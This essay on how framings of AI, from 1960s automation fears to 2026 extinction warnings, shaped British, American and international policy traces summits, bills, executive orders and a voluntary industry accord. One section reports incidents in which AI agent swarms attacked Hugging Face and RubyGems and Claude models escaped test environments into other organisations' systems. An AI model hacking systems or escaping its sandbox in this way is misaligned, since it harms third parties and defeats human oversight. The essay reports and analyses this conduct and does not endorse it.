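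Schiff's Twitter study may be the most dated. Its three frames did not include AI safety, which has since become prominent enough for government summits. The people who discussed AI online in 2018 were also a much narrower group than those who discuss it now. The public's influence on Congress could have grown since then as more voters came to care about AI, or shrunk as companies and campaigners took their case directly to members. The data are too old to show which happened.

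There is little newer evidence on individual legislators. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. In March 2026, 40 Ohio state legislators answered an anonymous poll, which Axios reported in *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, but they were still unsure how to regulate it or who should do so. If that uncertainty is common, legislators may still read expert information. But those who use AI every day can now compare what think tanks send them with their own experience, which few could do in 2021.

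State legislators from both parties gave their reasons for acting in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. They noted that social media had spread widely while Congress passed no major privacy law after 1998, and they expected Congress to fail to act on AI as well. They also cited a survey in which 67 per cent of respondents feared that government oversight of AI might not go far enough. Politicians choose their reasons carefully in a public letter, so it is weak evidence of what first caught their attention. It does suggest that they expected Congress's past inaction and the polling to persuade colleagues in both parties.

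## How did framings enter government policy before September 2026?

Government actions after a framing became popular are a better test of its influence than politicians' open letters, though other events at the time may also explain those actions. The United States has the longest record because a similar debate about computers took place in Washington in the 1960s.

### The automation debate of the 1960s

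In early 1961, as a recession ended, *Time* magazine reported that many labour experts blamed automation for much of US unemployment. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) recounts that President Kennedy asked Congress that May to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers. Congress passed a retraining law the following year.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) thought such measures far too small. Its members, who included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, wrote to President Johnson in March 1964. Two of their three revolutions were in weapons and human rights, but they were most concerned with "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They reasoned as follows:

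1. Cybernation allows almost unlimited production with less and less human labour.
2. Most people can buy goods only because they have jobs.
3. As machines replace workers, people buy less, so other workers lose their jobs too.
4. The country therefore acquires a permanent class of poor and jobless people "in the midst of potential abundance".

The memorandum was utopian about production and close to catastrophic about employment. Its main remedy was an adequate income for every family as a matter of right. For the transition, the committee wanted 100,000 extra teachers trained each year, up to a million low-cost homes a year, and at least $2 billion a year of public works. It estimated that the public works would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, enough for at most one in twenty of the eight million people it thought wanted work.

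The committee also proposed that government use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, in which the committee asks planners to encourage technology rather than slow it down to protect the existing system. Newspaper readers got a simpler message. Elrod (2018), in *Fully Automated Luxury Socialism*, notes that the *New York Times* put the guaranteed income in a front-page headline and mentioned public jobs only on page 20.

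The White House sent a polite reply two weeks later. Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technology and the economy, so the memorandum can't have caused it. Congress created the commission that August, and its 14 members included union leaders, company heads and the economist Robert Solow.

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, rejected both the idea that a "glut of productivity" would soon make jobs obsolete and the complacent view that there was no problem. Output per hour of work had grown by about 2 per cent a year before 1947 and by 3.2 per cent a year since, which the commission considered a substantial increase but not a sharp break with the past. It blamed the high unemployment on weak demand, which it said determined how many people were out of work and for how long,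 while technology affected which workers lost their jobs. It calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of economic growth a year between 1953 and 1960 would have stopped unemployment from rising.

The commission also found that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach the market and another five to have a large effect on the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument about the slow spread of AI.

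Despite this calmer diagnosis, the commission wanted government to act as employer of last resort, put a floor under family incomes and offer 14 years of free public education. It disagreed with the Ad Hoc Committee about the cause of unemployment but agreed with much of its remedy, which shows that people who diagnose a problem differently can still want the same law.

Congress enacted little of this. Prout (2023) attributes the shelving of the commission's proposals to economic change and political caution in *Guaranteed Income? 14th Grade?*. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 per cent in May 1961 to 3.8 per cent by the month the commission reported. The commission credited the tax cuts and other fiscal policies that began in 1964, and it expected the Vietnam War to reduce unemployment further. Those who blamed weak demand could cite that fall, which also removed the most visible evidence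 for predictions of mass joblessness.

The income guarantee came closest to becoming law several years later, when the automation scare had passed. According to Widerquist, in *The Deep and Enduring History of Universal Basic Income*, the House passed a diluted version in 1971, and it fell ten votes short in the Senate. Automation may have helped to spread the idea, but it was never the only argument for it. Robert Theobald, an early promoter who had signed the 1964 memorandum, feared the computer revolution. Welfare activists wanted the guarantee because existing benefits were meagre and demeaning, and economists such as Milton Friedman wanted a simpler system. Food stamps and a tax credit for low-paid workers were partly compromises with the movement for a guaranteed income.

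### Economic growth and social problems

Official writing about AI before ChatGPT was mostly hopeful. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) covers 49 policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international bodies, consultancies, think tanks and civil society groups in the European Union and the United States. It includes only self-contained documents about AI policy, and leaves out ethics guidelines and reports on single sectors.

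Ulnicane found that these documents gave AI two main purposes, which were economic growth and help with large social problems such as disease, poverty and climate change. The case for growth often included a warning about falling behind. A White House report cited a forecast that AI could double annual growth rates in some countries by 2035, and the European Commission wrote that "European industry cannot miss the train". The documents usually mentioned the two aims together and hardly discussed whether they might conflict. They also tended to treat AI as a technical fix for problems that have political causes.

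On governance, Ulnicane and colleagues found that the documents attributed the neglect of society's needs to the dominance of a few large companies. The documents gave the state the job of both promoting AI and guarding against its risks. They presented public engagement as very promising but said little about how to stop powerful interests from capturing it.

A study of official texts can't show what governments later did, and leaving out ethics guidelines probably made the documents look more focused on growth. The sample is still useful evidence about timing, because catastrophe was not one of the main frames even though well-known people were already warning of it. This matches what Schiff found in American federal strategy documents.

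### Britain's change of emphasis

British policy changed quickly in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the country's AI regulation, dates British concern about catastrophic AI risks to around 2012, although discussion of regulation then focused on bias and discrimination. By 2022 the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy, in which existing regulators would regulate particular uses of AI lightly. It confirmed this approach in a white paper in March 2023, a week after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

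In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. The one-sentence warning about extinction followed within a week. In June, Sunak announced an AI safety summit, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. There the government turned a small expert taskforce into the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

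Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that a sense of crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity caused Britain to change its approach. Cheung's analysis treats ideas as causes of policy, alongside interests and institutions, and examines how people define a problem and which responses then seem reasonable. On this account, the ability to set the agenda for digital policy is a form of power, because those who define the danger influence what government does about it.

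The order of events partly supports Cheung. The March white paper did not call for a world summit on catastrophic risk. But the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce in April, before the extinction statement, and it presented the money as a way to build British capability as well as safety. Ministers had also learned more about what AI could do from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which might have changed their minds without any talk of crisis. Sunak had a diplomatic motive too, since he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. It is hard to separate these causes by studying one country, so it would help to compare Britain with governments that heard the same warnings and did less.

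The government also changed its institutions much more than its laws. In a speech before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction warning, told people not to lose sleep over it and declined to rush into regulation. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (Technology & Science Insights and Foresight, 2023), which government analysts published that same month, set out scenarios and was marked "not a statement of government policy". An institute that tests models was a convenient response to an alarming problem because it was fairly cheap, companies would cooperate with it, and it needed no vote in Parliament.

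Other framings remained available throughout. In *A New National Purpose*, published two weeks after the extinction statement, the former party leaders Blair and Hague (2023) promised Britain a "world-leading future" through AI. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) warned against neglecting more mundane damage to shared culture and knowledge, such as chatbots replacing other people in online life.

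The UK's Labour government, elected in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the summer of 2026. In January 2025 it accepted a plan to expand the use of AI. Its response, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, promised a new supercomputer and said that researchers' access to existing ones in Bristol and Cambridge would help "drive economic growth".

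A month later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would keep studying chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a team with the Home Office to work on crimes such as fraud and child abuse, but it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair said it had concentrated on security from the start, so the new name may have changed its public image more than its research. The ministers' wish for growth and good relations with the new American administration would explain the timing better than any new finding about AI, since no one had shown that the systems had become safer.

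### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit that Britain started became a series, and each host gave it a new title.

| Summit | Declaration | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models; also mentioned bias and privacy | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
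| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Made safety, innovation and inclusion joint aims | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI and wider access to it | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Stressed wider access, economic growth and social benefit, through voluntary cooperation | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain |

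The increase in signatories is weak evidence that agreement grew. Britain invited fewer than thirty governments to Bletchley, while France and India invited far more. None of the declarations was binding, so governments gave up little by signing. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text while the head of its delegation publicly rejected global governance of AI.

The summits' titles changed from safety to action to impact while AI was becoming more capable. Politics and the hosts' interests explain the change better than new capabilities do. If capabilities had driven the agenda, the Paris summit should have focused more on catastrophe than Bletchley did. France wanted investment in its AI industry, and President Macron announced €109 billion of it around the summit. India wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology.

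The American election mattered too. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but they did not necessarily share a framing of AI. Vice President J. D. Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Britain said it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security.

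AI capabilities may also have had some influence on policy through competition with China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. This made China look like a closer rival, and a government that fears losing a race has less reason to slow down.

Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examined the Bletchley summit and early work on generative AI by the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries. It judged these efforts against the idea of responsible innovation, which asks what a technology is for and gives the public a say in it, and found that they dealt mainly with risk. EUI's *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* similarly argues that dangerous capabilities and safety tests took up much of the discussion at Bletchley, leaving less attention for the question of who controls AI.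 The summits in Paris and New Delhi responded to these criticisms in their wording, but a promise of "inclusive" AI does not give anyone a vote on what companies build.

Some of the work begun at Bletchley continued after the language changed. The governments there commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, and its experts published full editions shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

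### Washington from safety to a race

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which was the senator's own greatest worry.

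Congress did not create the agency. In the hearings Leach studied, the witnesses, who were mostly from industry, helped define which kinds of regulation seemed realistic, and some alternatives came to look infeasible or even anti-American. Altman later changed his position, and by May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before companies released their models would be disastrous.

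President Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in October 2023 that covered catastrophic misuse as well as present harms. It required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that no public model was then known to have reached. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden was already concerned about AI and grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. The film may have influenced him, but his staff had already been working on AI policy for months. Seven companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments in July, three months before the order.

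A president can issue an executive order without a majority in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Republicans had promised this in their platform six months earlier, calling the order a barrier to innovation that imposed left-wing ideas. Trump's election is therefore enough to explain the repeal. Framing may have helped get the promise into the platform, as may the technology investors who supported Trump, including Andreessen.

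The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It described "a race to achieve global dominance" and recommended removing regulations, building data centres faster and exporting American AI. Talk of a race began before Trump's second term. Newspapers were comparing AI to the space race before 2019, and Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared.

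The race framing has also led to different policies. Biden used competition with China to justify restricting chip exports to it, and Trump used it to justify deregulation at home. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. Supporters and opponents of the decision both wanted the United States to win the race, but supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, while opponents argued that they would help China catch up.

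The plan also kept much of the earlier concern about catastrophe. It recommended testing advanced models for national security risks, checking companies that sell synthetic DNA, and supporting research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But it also directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. As in Britain, the shift from safety to security kept catastrophic misuse on the agenda but removed some present harms. Party politics is a simpler explanation for this change than talk of extinction crowding out those harms, because Republicans had long opposed rules on bias and misinformation. People who fear such crowding out could still cite the plan as evidence.

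In July 2025 the Senate resisted one part of the deregulatory programme, voting 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged state AI regulation for years. Opponents of the measure talked mostly about children, artists and states' rights, and much less about extinction. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them.

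### California's second attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on catastrophic risk from AI that framed the problem in much the same way but proposed different remedies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it aimed to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
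| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent such harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers |
| Penalties | Fines linked to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both treated AI as a possible cause of mass death, so the catastrophic framing alone can't explain why only SB 53 became law. That framing was enough to get SB 1047 through both houses of the legislature, but Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, so his objection about model size can't have been decisive.

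Lobbying probably mattered more. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. SB 53 required much less. Several large developers already published safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Wiener kept the description of the problem but replaced the solution with one the industry found easier to accept, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

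After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating the most advanced models. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. They wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the few months since their draft. So new capabilities may have strengthened the case for a law, while the experts supplied a version that Newsom could sign.

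Newsom had a further reason to sign SB 53. Biden's executive order on AI had been revoked and no federal law had replaced it, so he could present the bill as California filling a gap. When he signed it, he also presented it as good for innovation.

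## What happened after AI researchers warned of extinction in September 2026?

SB 53 came out of a year of expert advice and negotiation. Less than a year after Newsom signed it, the catastrophic framing got much more attention when staff at one of the leading AI companies said publicly that the technology might kill everyone. Members of Congress from both parties responded within days, but they had not passed a law by early December.

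### Warnings and hacking at the same time

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many who sound measured in the press are frightened in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) collected replies from current employees who agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

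Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low, and NDTV quoted this in *AI could kill us all by decade end*. He was worried about superintelligence built by self-improving AI systems.

Critics have long suspected that such warnings are advertising. Coxon was harder to accuse of this than most, because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had only four months to learn what senior people privately think, so his colleagues' agreement matters more than his own account. Together they are good evidence that some of the people building AI fear it, but weaker evidence of the danger itself, since Hubinger's 10 per cent was a personal estimate.

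The warnings came after a summer of bad news about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

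More disclosures followed Coxon's post. On 11 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. So a senator alarmed by mid-September could have been reacting to the warning, the attacks or both.

One way to separate them is to look at the reasons people gave. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay Anthropic's chief executive published on Saturday 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also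 cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they pressed for a vote on their bill. But Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him, and reporters in Washington mostly credited Coxon with getting Congress to pay attention.

The timing allows a rough comparison as well. In February 2026, before the summer's attacks, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with the warning that "the world is in peril", and the political response was much smaller. In August there had been disclosures of hacking but no resignation on this scale, and a few legislators were working on bills. Dozens of members called for urgent action only after Coxon's post. Each probably added something to the other, though public opinion on AI was changing for other reasons during those months. (What the attacks reveal about the causes of AI harm is a separate question.)

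### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, about 19 times as many as the 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024. Sharma's post had roughly one million in its first 48 hours. One person can account for several views, but the gap is far too large for repeat views to explain.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points to the backlash against data centres. Several pollsters found that public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict the industry they had earlier welcomed. People who already resented AI companies over their electricity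 bills may have been more willing to believe the worst about those companies.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and others then encounter it more often. Since this can happen as easily to a true claim as to a false one, on this account the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right, and early luck may have decided which of several similar warnings spread widely.

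Lichtenberg gives less weight to the hacking, although it also happened between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. The support of named colleagues was new as well. Since only one warning spread this far and only a handful didn't, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

The episode doesn't necessarily contradict the message tests in which expert opinion and extinction did badly. In those tests, people reported what they found compelling or whether they had changed their minds, whereas a post can get 115 million views partly from people who think it is absurd.

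### Bills that were already waiting

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days of the warnings, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress.

Most of the main proposals were older than the panic.

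| Sponsors | What they proposed | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican), House | Developers must build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate | Before the warnings |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Before the warnings |
| Trahan (Democrat) and Obernolte (Republican), House | The Frontier Act, a comprehensive law on AI | Before the warnings |
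| Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and report them | In draft by July |
| Sanders (independent), Senate, and Casar (Democrat), House | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators | In the news by 3 September |
| Kennedy (Republican), Senate | A kill switch controlled by companies, not the government | Mid-September |
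| Gallego (Democrat), Senate | A select committee on AI from both parties, with power to issue subpoenas | After the warnings |

Their age fits Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before the problem they are attached to, and it means Coxon can't take credit for most of them. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) repeats a claim that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. But Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* reported that the three senators were close to proposing one by the end of July, so the resignation may have revived their talks but didn't start them.

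That bill had the best prospects. John Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority, and Cruz chairs the committee that would handle it. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources thought that it was the only one that could pass before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Politico reported an impasse a day later.

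On 29 September Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said the two parties still had not agreed on the text. Any committee work would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

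The July dispute gives some idea of what the disagreement may have been about. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. So the company whose staff sounded the alarm had helped to delay the most promising bill, although one of its two demands would have made the law stricter. Everybody in those talks accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe, but they still disagreed about who should have the power to stop a company.

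The other proposals differed even more. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and John Kennedy wanted to leave the off switch with the companies, though both were responding to the same fear. Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September, a faster procedure that any senator can block. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably also in the lame duck session.

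Ruben Gallego's proposed select committee had wide support among Democrats, and Ted Lieu had privately suggested something similar to the party's House leaders. One senior Democrat, who thought Coxon was wrong, liked the idea because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI. Some members disliked it because existing committees might lose some of their jurisdiction. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to create one if his party won.

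### The case against acting

President Trump rejected the warnings. In Ireland on 13 September, he said "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. The next day, on his social network, Truth Social, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX" and compared it to his own impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and said that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way.

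Trump had some reason to question AI leaders' motives, because large companies often welcome rules that small competitors can't afford. But AI leaders seldom ask for rules that would bankrupt their own companies, so he also exaggerated what they want. Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside each company with the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments, and then the democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei said this did not mean halting model training.

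David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the laboratories could slow themselves down if they thought AI was moving too fast. House Speaker Mike Johnson took up the argument. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rules for a technology that Congress doesn't yet understand. He wanted the company heads to meet Trump and congressional leaders first. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, concluded that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029.

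Sacks was partly right, since a company can do some things alone, as Anthropic did when it committed itself to outside evaluators. Slowing down alone is harder because of less careful rivals, as MIRI argues. A joint slowdown would need government help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

People on the left also distrusted the companies but drew different conclusions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself.

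In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the *American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) accused Coxon of setting off "mass panic", which they called the worst setting for good policy. They asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They also suspected that the AI companies wanted a slowdown because of their heavy spending, and described plans for joint standards as the beginnings of a cartel.

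This is the most combative form of the status-quo framing, and its point about cartels is good. Competition law exists partly to stop large firms from agreeing to hold back, and permission to do so would be valuable to them whatever their reasons. The argument that existing law is enough is less convincing. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers can be sued afterwards, but that is different from requiring it to test the agents first.

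The companies' finances don't settle the argument about motives. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could make "confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A sceptic can read that warning as advertising, but companies also use a prospectus to tell investors what might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which makes advertising a less likely explanation.

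### Did the public become more worried?

YouGov's polling suggests that concern about AI has become a matter of political identity. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. In the more recent poll, concern had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent.

Those figures span about three years, so the September warnings can explain at most part of the change. During that time Trump returned to office and made AI one of his causes, which may have put liberals off AI and reassured conservatives. The fight over data centres also took place in those years. To isolate the effect of the warnings, pollsters would need to have asked the same question shortly before 8 September and again shortly afterwards.

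YouGov's figure of 53 per cent from October 2025 is much closer in time, but it is not a reliable "before" because YouGov worded that question differently. People can be concerned about a disaster they think unlikely, or expect one without worrying much, so two questions about the same danger may give different totals on the same day. The difference between the two figures would reflect the change in wording as well as any change in opinion. The 53 per cent also covers the public as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the 61 per cent for liberals. Quinnipiac found little change since March on a different question, whether AI will do more harm than good.

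Public opinion on data centres was clearer. By early September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71 per cent opposed having a data centre in their own area. House leaders seem to have noticed. Johnson showed no sign of planning a broad AI law, but he scheduled a narrow bill on data centres for the week after the warnings. Congress has more experience dealing with complaints about electricity bills than with warnings of extinction.

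### A voluntary accord

The most visible federal response was an agreement that no legislator had to vote for. On 29 September, the day the Senate talks were reported to have stalled, Trump met technology executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

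- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are fixed.

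The accord's text covers much of what the milder bills would have required, and its clause on hacking directly addresses the summer's incidents. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump called it only "morally binding". SB 53 is narrower in some ways, but California can fine a company that breaks it.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws. Sacks treated it as the solution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A voluntary promise can prepare companies for a law by getting them used to its requirements, or it can give legislators a reason not to pass one. Two months later, there was no sign of which effect this promise would have.

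On the same day, Trump tried to change how AI is framed by signing an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for it (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). People who warn of extinction use almost the same word, "superintelligence", for what they fear most. If the new usage catches on, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on all AI, including chatbots, and Sanders will have a harder time explaining his bill.

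The White House also took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while Trump was calling the fear of losing control of AI a hoax. The hotline is a modest measure, but people with that fear had reason to want it.

### From the midterms to early December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so the result should not be read as a vote about extinction. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", though he had a reason to emphasize it because he was promoting a bill. Both may be right, since a subject can come up everywhere without deciding many votes.

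By mid-September, potential Democratic candidates for higher office saw an opportunity and were competing to respond to the AI threat, according to the Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026). Democrats were still setting out their plans in early December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

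None of the bills in the table had become law by then. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that proposals on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee and that members were looking ahead to the next Congress. The accord, the order on terminology and the steps towards a hotline all came from the president, who could act without Congress.

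The companies kept making proposals. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. By then, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. They proposed measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Within a week, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much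 of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Both companies now publicly supported limits, but they had not agreed on how to tell when a model had reached one.

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. The warnings seem to have strengthened the government's language, as earlier warnings did in 2023, while the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 have been delayed further.

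### Which streams met?

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". Everett and Gold reported a week later that the window for action before the election was "essentially shut". By Kingdon's definition, the window had probably never opened, because his three streams did not come together.

Legislators had a vivid warning from insiders and a run of real incidents, as much as an advocate could hope for in the problem stream. The incidents come closer than the warning to what Birkland calls a focusing event, since they were sudden and revealed a possible harm. But companies and newspapers disclosed them one at a time over several weeks, and the damage was small, so no single event focused attention on the risks of AI as the Exxon Valdez spill did on those of oil.

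The policy stream was less ready than the number of bills suggested, because specialists had not yet worked the leading bill into a form that both parties and the main companies could accept. The dispute over disclosure and injunctions might have been settled if there had been more time before the attention arrived.

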